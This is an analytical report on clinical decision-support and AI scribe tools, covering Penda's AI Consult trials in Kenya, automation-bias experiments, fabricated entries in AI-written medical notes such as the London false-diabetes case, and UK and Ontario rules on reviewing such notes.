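From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to 57 randomly chosen clinicians at 15 clinics, who handled 20,589 visits. The other 49 clinicians worked without it and handled 18,990. The total is 39,579 visits, 270 fewer than the 39,849 in the paper's headline. The software also ran during the visits of clinicians without the tool, in what Penda calls shadow mode, logging its assessments without showing them to anyone.

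A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the raters, who applied a demanding standard, found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

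The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, but random disagreement usually hides a difference between groups rather than creating one. A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the written record, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the study the median note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Fuller notes might account for much of the 32% fall in history-taking errors, but they are a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions.

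OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physician raters, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several OpenAI and Penda employees are co-authors. Blinding the raters limited how far this involvement could affect individual ratings, but OpenAI, which sells the model, still helped decide how to measure and present the model's success.

### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

For the first month, clinicians with AI Consult received some training but no further support. Penda tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning that the final verdict on some part of the visit was red. At first this happened in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts made little difference.

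In March Penda began an active roll-out. A respected colleague at each clinic promoted the tool and coached the others. Managers discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and every clinician received their left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the group without AI.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult, February | Reduction with AI Consult, March and April |
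|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The February reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors are small enough to be due to chance. Coaching may not explain why the benefit tripled, because Penda was also repairing the software in February. Responses had slowed badly as more clinicians used the software at once, and red alerts did not always appear on the screen. No group had the repaired software without the coaching, so the study can't separate their effects.

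An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during that first month. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them, because Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged alerts. The failure was Penda's if the alerts never appeared, but at least partly the clinician's if the clinician clicked past them. To answer fairly for such a death, a deployer needs a log of what was on the screen from the first day of use.

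The rankings also made clinicians answerable for unresolved alerts, because managers could now see who had them. This gave clinicians a reason to take alerts seriously, but also to comply with ones that were wrong. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections to patients who, according to the notes, were vomiting up everything they swallowed.

### A trial with patient outcomes

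In the first study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said in a follow-up call that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and most patients did not answer the call. In a later trial focused on patients' health, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They published the trial in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice, but had no role in the research.

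Researchers telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. They counted treatment as having failed if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that AI Consult helped patients.

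The trial doesn't contradict the earlier study either. It was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 20 per 1,000 patients to 10. If a 13% drop in treatment errors reduced treatment failures by the same proportion, they would fall to about 17 per 1,000, far too small a change for this trial to detect reliably. A difference was also less likely to appear because this time nobody added incentives to use the tool. And the trial started four days after the first study ended, in the same clinics, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the tool.

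Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers thought that 72% of these responses were unjustified. In many visits, then, the software alerted the one person who could fix a real problem, but the problem remained.

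After the trial, nobody outside the clinics was required to monitor the tool's advice. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool fell outside its scope. The treating clinician remained fully responsible for each patient, and Penda and its suppliers were responsible for maintaining the software.

### When the advice is wrong

Clinicians at Penda often failed to follow good advice. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues studied the opposite failure, following bad advice, among physicians in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). They recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. For half of the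 physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians who got sound advice throughout averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who got some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18 points for naming the correct diagnosis.

These averages appear to cover all six cases, and both groups received sound advice in three of them. If the whole loss occurred in the other three, it averaged about 28 points per case. Only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did may have been even larger.

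The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with a partly unreliable model do worse than physicians with none. Half of the cases also included wrong advice, far more than a decent model would produce. But the trial does show that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the model were not enough to protect physicians from wrong advice.

A newer model would make fewer mistakes of its own, but that has little bearing on this result because the researchers inserted the mistakes themselves. Fewer mistakes might even make physicians less alert to the remaining ones. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a second trial with ChatGPT-5.1, and the trial enrolled 72 AI-trained physicians. It tests whether a nudge can make physicians match their scrutiny to the quality of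 the advice, so it is more a test of a remedy than a repeat of the first experiment.

### Do the clinician and the model fail on the same cases?

Accuracy figures do not show how often clinicians and a language model get the same cases wrong, so *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that each hospital measure this overlap on its own patients before adopting a model. The paper contains no data from a real audit. It does give reasons to expect partial overlap. For instance, models do not get tired as doctors do, but they learn from text that doctors wrote and may pick up the same bad habits. Some cases are also hard for doctors and models alike.

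In the proposed audit, a clinician records a diagnosis and plan without help. Evaluators run a fixed version of the model on the same information, then score both answers against a standard chosen in advance. This puts every case into one of four groups. Amoei and colleagues illustrate it with an invented audit of 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
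| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 95 cases and the model in 75. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 7 cases (1,000 × 0.095 × 0.075). They are both wrong in 15, or twice as many. (The formula used for pairs of mammogram readers gives a correlation of only about 0.1, which shows how little correlation it takes to double a small number.)

The paper suggests that a hospital might reject a tool if such double failures exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. The model in this example would fail that test. Yet it is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong, and a hospital that rejected it would lose the chance to catch those 80 errors. The more important numbers are how many of those errors clinicians would correct, and in how many of the 60 cases where only the model is wrong they would abandon a correct answer because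 of the model. An audit of separate answers can't measure either, so Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat it with clinicians using the model.

The rule also needs many cases. According to the paper's calculation, a clinician and a model whose errors were unrelated would pass in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits of 20,000. Few hospitals will find experts to judge that many. A smaller audit could still be worth doing to get the four counts, without applying the pass mark.

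Shadow mode at Penda produces close to the kind of record such an audit needs, since it logs the model's result while the clinician works unaided. The first Penda study also gives some evidence of the shared failures. Treatment errors were less common when the last check on the treatment came back green, but the physician raters still found one in 34% of those visits, compared with 54% after yellow and 68% after red. Some of the clinicians in the green visits saw the result, and others were in the group that saw nothing.

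Amoei and colleagues recommend that, once a hospital has adopted a model, clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's output, and that named people have the power to pause the tool. Each new version of the model would need a new audit. They also want the hospital to check whether, as the model improves on average, more of its remaining errors fall on cases that clinicians also get wrong.

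### Does a second person help?

When the clinician and the model disagree, Amoei and colleagues would send the case to a second clinician. An aviation experiment gives some reason to doubt that two people notice more than one person does. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. Linda Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

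Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They flew a simple simulator in which they had to keep a marker on a moving target, watch several gauges and report points on a map. An automated aid announced when something needed a response, but it missed six events and gave the wrong instruction six other times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped monitor the display while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

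On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction didn't help, nor did telling students they must verify. Teaching them specifically about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but they still missed just as many unannounced events.

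The participants were students doing a game-like task in which nobody could get hurt, and 48 crews of each size may have been too few to detect a modest benefit. Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted among professional pilots flying in pairs, though that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

The simulator's co-pilot looked at the same display as the pilot, relied on the same aid and had arithmetic to do, whereas the plotter in Seifert and Hutchins's navigation teams did a different job from the bearing observer. A second person who shares the first person's display and aid adds some attention but hardly any new perspective.

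Two doctors who look at a model's output together could end up with the same view, whether or not it matches the output. In the Stockholm breast-screening study, knowing that two colleagues had seen nothing may have led radiologists to dismiss the AI's warnings. A second clinician who settles disagreements should therefore assess the patient before learning what the first clinician or the model concluded.

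### Advice first, warnings afterwards

In the Pakistani trial, physicians could read the model's answer before they had worked out their own. A wrong answer then gave them both a diagnosis and the reasons for it. AI Consult responds only after the clinician has entered something in the record, so she already has an opinion to compare with the warning. But a consultation involves a series of decisions, and the tool also gives advice before some of them. It comments on the history before the clinician has made a diagnosis, and its red alerts suggest an action.

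Answering second can affect the model too. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Everett and others in which a clinician and a model each proposed diagnoses. In 58 sampled cases, the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. This is a problem for any tool that checks decisions, since it has to see a decision to check it. The model could list its own diagnoses from the history and test results before seeing the clinician's, then compare the two lists. This would slow its responses, however, and Penda chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because late advice was no use to its clinicians.

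Clinicians also adapt to a check once they know it is there. Penda's designers first showed nothing when the model had no concerns, but clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. The designers added the green tick so that clinicians could carry on. This solved the problem, but it also made the absence of a warning look like approval. In three of the incidents that Penda reviewed in the AI group, the tool gave no warning that would have led to safer care. In one of them, a patient in the first three months of pregnancy received a drug that is unsafe at that stage.

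Some arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose that clinicians make 10 errors in 100 visits and a check gets half of them corrected, which leaves 5. If clinicians come to rely on the check and start making 20 errors, 10 will get through, as many as before the check existed. In general, if clinicians make errors at a rate e and a check corrects a share c of them, the benefit disappears once their own error rate reaches:

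e / (1 − c)

The reduction in treatment errors at Penda was 13%. A check that corrects that share of errors would have no net benefit if clinicians made 15% more errors of their own.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people can relax by much more than that. In another experiment in Skitka's NASA report, 80 students used the same simulator with or without the automated aid. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They still did better overall because the aid was right most of the time.

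The first Penda study found a change in the opposite direction. The share of visits in which the tool's first verdict on some part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, and stayed at 45% to 50% among those who didn't. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning from the tool. That is plausible because a red alert includes a reason and appears while the patient is still in the room, whereas the simulator's aid taught the students nothing about reading gauges.

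The same software that gave the feedback also measured the improvement. Clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that avoid red alerts, and they were also being coached at the time. The feedback could teach them only about the kinds of error the model catches. They got a green tick for the kinds it misses, so the fall in red alerts doesn't show whether they were becoming more careless about those. The study also lasted only 11 weeks, which is perhaps too short for clinicians to lose old habits, even if they can pick up new ones in that time. Agweyu and colleagues leave open whether long reliance on such tools erodes clinicians' skills.

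Penda could use its existing shadow mode to find out. A year or two after clinicians started using the tool, it could hide the alerts from a randomly chosen group for a few weeks and have physicians compare the group's unaided work with its work from before the tool arrived. Penda would have to tell these clinicians that the alerts were off, because otherwise some of them would rely on a check they could no longer see. This may already have happened in that first month, if anyone on a night shift took a blank screen to mean that the tool had found no problems.

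## AI-written notes and summaries: errors that enter the record

At Penda's clinics, clinicians write the record and a language model checks it. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, reverse these roles, and so do tools that summarise incoming letters. A person is supposed to catch the software's mistakes before they enter the patient's record. People who were not at the consultation may rely on that record for years.

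### How tonsillitis became diabetes

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London got a letter inviting him to a yearly eye screening for people with diabetes, which he had never had. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traces the mistake to one entry in his medical record, which Fortune reviewed.

The man's general practice used Annie, an Anima Health tool that summarises incoming documents and suggests codes for the record. The entry appeared at about the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it didn't mention tonsillitis. It described chest pain and breathlessness from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", and listed type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses. It gave the document's source as "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road, Health City.

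The software was the first place the error could have been stopped. The address looks like filler text from a template, and checking it against a list of real hospitals would have caught it. Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions, so where the text came from remains unexplained.

A medical summariser, the member of staff who reviews such summaries before they go into the record, had the next chance to catch the mistake. Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, said that the summariser noticed it and started on a corrected version, but got distracted and saved the original. On this account, the summariser met all four conditions for detection. The check failed afterwards, because the software let the summariser save a draft they had already rejected. A program that discarded the draft once someone began to correct it would have made this slip less likely.

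The false entry presumably led to the eye-screening invitation. The screening service invites people who have the diagnosis, and whoever sent the letter probably had nothing to check the diagnosis against.

The patient could have checked the record against his own history, but he saw only an appointment letter. He worried briefly that he had diabetes without knowing it, then decided that the letter was an administrative mistake. Like the UCSF nurse with her 38½ tablets, he noticed something odd and found an innocent explanation.

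The next day he had a routine blood test that was already scheduled. The nurse questioned the diagnosis, the patient said he wasn't diabetic, and they looked through the record together. Catching the error took both of them, because only the nurse could open the record and only the patient could say that it was wrong. He later asked for his full records and found the entry labelled as Annie's work.

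Noble called the incident a "one-off case of human error". That describes the summariser's slip, but not the false summary that was saved by mistake, or the decision to let the record's accuracy depend on one person's uninterrupted attention. It also places the fault with the summariser, who was the first to notice the error. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

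Calling the error a "one-off" implies that the practice's other summaries don't contain similar errors. Supporting that claim would require comparing a sample of them with the original letters, and Noble mentioned no such comparison. This error came to light because it triggered a letter and the patient happened to see a nurse the next day. A false diagnosis that triggered no letter might stay in the record unnoticed.

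### How often scribes get things wrong

Anyone who doubts the summary of a letter can check it against the letter. An AI scribe's note is based on a conversation, so unless the clinic keeps the recording, only the people who were in the room can say what the note should contain. Many tests of scribes therefore use staged or recorded consultations.

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, gave two simulated recordings to companies that wanted approval to sell scribes to health professionals there. Medical professionals then judged the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) sets out what they found for the 20 vendors that won approval:

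| Problem in the notes | Vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Invented information, such as "no masses found" | 9 |
| Missed key mental-health details in at least one note | 17 |
| Missed mental-health issues or key details of them in both notes | 6 |

These figures count vendors that made a mistake at least once, so they don't show how often a typical note is wrong. They may also make the products look more accurate than they are. Vendors generated the notes without the evaluators watching and could have run each recording several times, although they had to declare that the notes were unedited. Accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 points, compared with 159 for a presence in Ontario, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still reach the required 371.

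In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of AI models then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived this process in 31.3% of notes. Two clinicians separately reviewed samples and upheld 32 of 33 surviving errors. But they also upheld all the errors they were shown that the panel had rejected, so either the panel was too strict or clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone has flagged.

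The surviving errors included substitutions, inventions and omissions. One scribe recorded nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps. Another halved a dose of paracetamol. Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, and in one of those calls the doctor had said that examining the patient was impossible. The scribes often made up facts that were missing from the recording. They had no access to patient records, which they often would have in a clinic. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, which a linked record might have prevented, lowers the rate to 24.8% of notes.

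Fox works for an AI-evaluation firm, which has an interest in showing that scribes need evaluating, though the team has released its instructions and results for others to check. The team also shows that any such error rate depends heavily on the standard used. Given the same evidence, the same model upheld 9.3% of suspected errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. Across the standards, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes were judged to contain an error.

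Error rates also depend on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite work by Asgari and others in which 50 doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If each sentence in a 20-sentence note has a 1.47% chance of containing an invention, about 26% of such notes will contain at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁰ = 0.26). The share will be smaller if inventions cluster in the same notes.

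*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot in UC Davis Health clinics in 2024. In the pilot, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and real information that was misattributed or included by accident in 9.3%. They judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a false record that the patient had diabetes. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained a potentially serious error.

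Estimates of the share of errors that are omissions vary widely. In the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compare with their own, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors, but only 23% in the three-scribe test. The gap nearly disappears when we count the notes that contain omissions, since Fox and colleagues found them in 15.4% of notes and the UC Davis physicians in 18%. A strict panel probably discards many omissions, because it is easy to argue that a missing detail didn't matter.

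People also make mistakes when they write notes. In one vendor's study that Fox and colleagues describe, raters found invented content in 31% of AI-written notes and in 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, also reports inaccuracies in both kinds of summary. Error rates are only part of the comparison, because a clinician who writes a note has to think about its contents, whereas one who signs a draft may only skim it.

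### What a reviewer can and cannot see

Human review helps but doesn't catch every error. *For the record*, a review of the research on these tools, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But those notes came from speech recognition, an older technology that turns dictation into text, and garbled words are often easier to spot than a language model's mistakes.

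The larger studies give no comparable figure for scribes. Fox and colleagues examined drafts that no clinician had corrected. At UC Davis, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited, which could mean that they had not read them. But they had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so many of the unedited notes may have been correct. To find out how many errors remain after editing, researchers would need to identify the errors in a set of drafts, let clinicians edit the drafts under normal working conditions, and look for the same errors in the signed notes.

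Some errors are likely to survive review. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) explains why omissions are especially difficult to catch. A reviewer can see a false statement and delete it, but to notice an omission she has to compare the note with her memory of the visit. In one of the consultations used by Fox and colleagues, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered. The clinician could read the full note, which contained no false statements, but it recorded a prescription and nothing about allergies.

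A clinician's memory of a visit fades as she sees more patients. At UC Davis, physicians rated the AI drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* describes a review of 27 articles in which some clinicians reported not recognising their own notes, or not remembering the patient at the next visit. The Edinburgh researchers point out that writing a note helps clinicians reason about the case and reflect on what the patient has said. If a scribe writes the note instead, the clinician may remember less of the visit, even though her memory is then the main check on the note.

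The drafts can also give clinicians nearly twice as many statements to verify as they would have written. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* reports an average of 19.1 separate claims in clinicians' notes and 36.9 in the AI's.

Some mistakes are obvious to the clinician who signs the note. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that an AI scribe in a Dutch-speaking clinic turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care". But one scribe that Fox and colleagues tested turned Cetraben, a skin cream, into cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Both are ordinary treatments, so only someone who remembers the prescription will notice the substitution.

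According to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians edit most heavily in the assessment and plan, where they record what they think is wrong and what they intend to do. That priority is sensible, but the largest group of errors in the three-scribe test concerned allergies and medicines, and the second largest concerned the patient's name or sex, which a doctor is unlikely to reread with much care.

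A second AI could check the draft against the transcript, but it might have the same difficulty with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the three-scribe study, includes instructions for an AI reviewer to go through each thing the note words differently from the transcript. Because that review starts from what the note contains, an allergy missing from the note may never come up. The reviewer also needs to check that each important fact in the transcript appears in the note. Even that would miss whatever nobody said aloud, such as a patient's expression or a swelling that the doctor felt but didn't describe.

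### Patients who found the mistakes

Patients can also catch errors in AI-written notes, because they were in the room and have only one visit to remember. In April 2026, Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults and separately collected 44 personal accounts. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, describes several patients who noticed errors that health professionals had missed. One, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it but called it a typo. Another, who has a communication disability, found that the AI-generated notes on the NHS app did not match what they remembered or had meant to say.

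The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* gives more of the watchdog's examples. One scribe dropped the word "null" from the result "null demyelination", which made it look as if the patient had the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. Another replaced a drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, though the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed the drug.

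Patients know which tablets they take, what they told the doctor and what the doctor told them to do next. Many of the errors that Fox and colleagues found concern these matters. The Next Web describes the patient as the person least equipped to know what the note should have contained, which is true of a test result but not of the Prozac example.

Patients can check a note only if they see it, and they have more reason to look if they know that software wrote it. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used, though for many of them there may not have been one. Reading a medical note also takes confidence and fluency, and the NHS employee who spoke to Nolan worried that many elderly or less literate patients would never notice such errors.

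The 44 accounts came from people who chose to send them in, so they can't show how common errors are or how many of them patients miss. One person found a clinic letter more accurate than some earlier ones. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes' notes contain more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own. In the poll, 69% said they would feel more comfortable with a scribe if the professional clearly committed to checking its work.

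### When the note becomes the evidence

Once a clinician has approved and saved a note, all of it normally looks equally reliable, because a later reader can't tell which sentences she checked and which she skimmed.

In one consultation used by Fox and colleagues, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the question about allergies, and the scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. If a clinician signs that note and the patient later comes in with a suspected heart attack, an emergency doctor may see the allergy and withhold aspirin, one of the standard treatments. A pharmacist who checks the order and any software that screens it will rely on the same record, so even when every check is done properly, their agreement is no evidence that the allergy is real. A handoff note that repeats the allergy would only make it look better established.

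An error can also start with an interpreter rather than the scribe. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes, ten in interpreting the patient's words and ten in interpreting the clinician's. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note, eight from the patient's words and three from the clinician's. The other carried over 12, ten from the patient's words and two from the clinician's. Fewer of the mistakes in the clinician's words reached the notes, presumably because the scribes also picked up what the clinician had actually said. A clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language hears the same faulty interpretation that the scribe records, so the draft will match her memory when she reviews it.

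To find an error like this, staff need a source that doesn't derive from the record. In the London case that source was the patient himself, and a fresh blood sugar test could have served the same purpose. Staff then have to correct every copy of the error, because removing a false diagnosis from a practice's system does not by itself remove it from a screening list or a letter already sent.

### The duty to check

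In the UK, two sets of official rules bear on who has to catch these errors. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides which products count as medical devices, and NHS England tells hospitals and practices how to use them.

The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026) says that a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a consultation, draft letters or suggest codes for matters explicitly discussed, with a clinician reviewing the result. A scribe is a medical device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or if it saves its notes without review and orders tests by itself. Even a scribe that only summarises becomes a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

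Suppliers on the NHS's approved list previously had to register their scribes as Class I devices, the lowest-risk class. As recently as May, the Auditor General of Ontario cited that requirement as an example of how to reduce inaccuracies. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that summarising involves judging what matters, and that clinicians and NHS trusts will now bear more responsibility for errors. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates were dismayed at the reliance on doctors to judge products they haven't been trained to assess.

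The Annie case suggests that Class I registration is a weak safeguard. Annie was a registered Class I device when it produced the false diagnoses, and outside certification begins only at Class IIa, which Anima Health was seeking. The new guidance covers voice tools, so it does not directly settle the status of a program that summarises letters. Still, device status requires the maker to monitor a product once it is in use, which matters when the other main safeguard is a clinician reading a draft.

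NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited in May 2026, requires users to check a scribe's notes and letters for accuracy before adding anything to the record, and makes them responsible for keeping the record correct. Its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to train staff, audit notes continually and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, asks boards to consider automation bias among the risks.

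The clinician's duty is clear, but the rules do little to help clinicians meet it. A practice could schedule a few minutes for review right after each visit, while the clinician still remembers it. *For the record* cites simulations in which editing a draft took an average of 4.5 minutes, which would use up much of the time that scribes are meant to save. A manufacturer could make its scribe write "not stated" when the recording doesn't include a detail, so that the reviewer sees a gap instead of an invented fact.

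Ontario is considering a different remedy, which is to make doctors confirm in the software that they have checked a note. The software did not require this, and the auditor recommended that vendors add it. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, responded that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, calls the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as buyers are disciplined and people review the notes.

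Requiring doctors to confirm that they have reviewed a note would remind them to check it and show later who had approved it. But it would not make omissions easier to see, and busy doctors may come to click the confirmation as automatically as they dismiss alerts. The summariser in London could truthfully have confirmed reviewing the summary, and the false diagnoses would still have entered the record.

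Nobody yet knows how many such errors have entered patient records in England. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to NHS patients, has opened an inquiry into AI scribes in hospitals and expects to report in summer 2027. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* warns that the processes for recognising and reporting AI-related incidents may not be mature enough to show whether anyone is identifying new risks.

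## Handoffs and shared awareness of the patient

At every change of shift, one hospital team hands its patients to another, which has to rely on what others have written down or say about them. Information can be lost in this handoff, called a handover in Britain. The incoming team can also notice a mistake, because its members have not yet made up their minds about the patient. Researchers disagree about how much the two teams need to know in common, and the question is more complicated when software holds part of the knowledge.

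### Endsley's three levels

Mica Endsley, an engineer whose early work was in aviation, gave the most widely used definition of situation awareness in 1988. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. Suppose a nurse reads a patient's blood pressure as 95 over 60 (perception). She knows that his upper figure is usually 150 and that he had an operation that morning, so she suspects bleeding (comprehension). She expects him to get worse within the hour (projection) and phones the surgeon. The levels need not come in that order. She might have measured his blood pressure because she already expected trouble.

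A handoff can fail at any of these levels. If the nurse passes on only the figure, her colleague may think it's a little low and plan to check again at midnight.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), whose examples are mostly military, adopts Endsley's distinction between team and shared situation awareness. Team situation awareness is the degree to which each member knows what they need to know for their own job. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which members have the same understanding of the matters their jobs have in common. The nurse and the surgeon both need to know that the man may be bleeding, while the physiotherapist needs to know only that he must stay in bed. The report stresses that information must reach the member who needs it, and that it is not enough for someone else on the team to have it. It also cites an analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies,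 from several fields, where situation awareness predicted performance.

### Awareness spread across a system

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and other researchers in Britain proposed a rival account. *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) illustrates it with a firefighter who carries a gas analyser. The analyser detects a toxic gas and compares the level with a threshold. The firefighter reads the display, judges that he is in danger and decides to leave the building. The incident commander sees him pause in the doorway, infers that the gas threatens the whole crew and orders everyone back to the vehicles.

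None of the three has the whole picture, and Stanton and colleagues argue that none of them needs it. They treat situation awareness as knowledge that a system of people and devices uses for a task. The system's members need compatible views, which may be very different from one another. They warn that looking for shared awareness could direct attention to the wrong parts of a task. They also suggest that members may know who or what holds a piece of information, and so can find it when needed. Doctors on night duty depend on this, because they can't remember the potassium levels of 40 patients but know where to look them up.

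*State-of-Science*, a later review by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, applies the idea to the cockpit that Hutchins studied. If someone stopped the pilots halfway through the descent and asked for the four speeds they had set, they could not answer, because the speed bugs on the dial hold those numbers. Several standard tests of situation awareness consist of such questions. The pilots would score badly on this question, although the cockpit as a whole has all the information needed to land.

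### What the two sides disagree about

Endsley's *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) attributes her critics' objections to misreadings of her model. Like Nardi, she holds that an object such as a display can carry information without being aware of anything. She also warns that, under the rival account, a team might count as sufficiently aware when the necessary fact is merely somewhere in the system. In the UCSF overdose, for example, the doctor knew that the boy took one tablet, but the nurse who was holding 38½ of them did not know enough to stop.

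This objection counts against a careless version of the distributed account. But Stanton and Salmon's own version, in *State-of-Science*, requires the parts of a system to be connected so that the right information reaches the right person or device at the right time. The ward at UCSF failed by that standard too, so the two sides would give a hospital much the same advice about that night.

The disagreement over whether machines can be aware is also smaller than it looks. The 2006 paper says that devices have awareness at least in the sense that they hold relevant information. Endsley agrees that they hold it, but she uses "awareness" only for a mind that understands the information.

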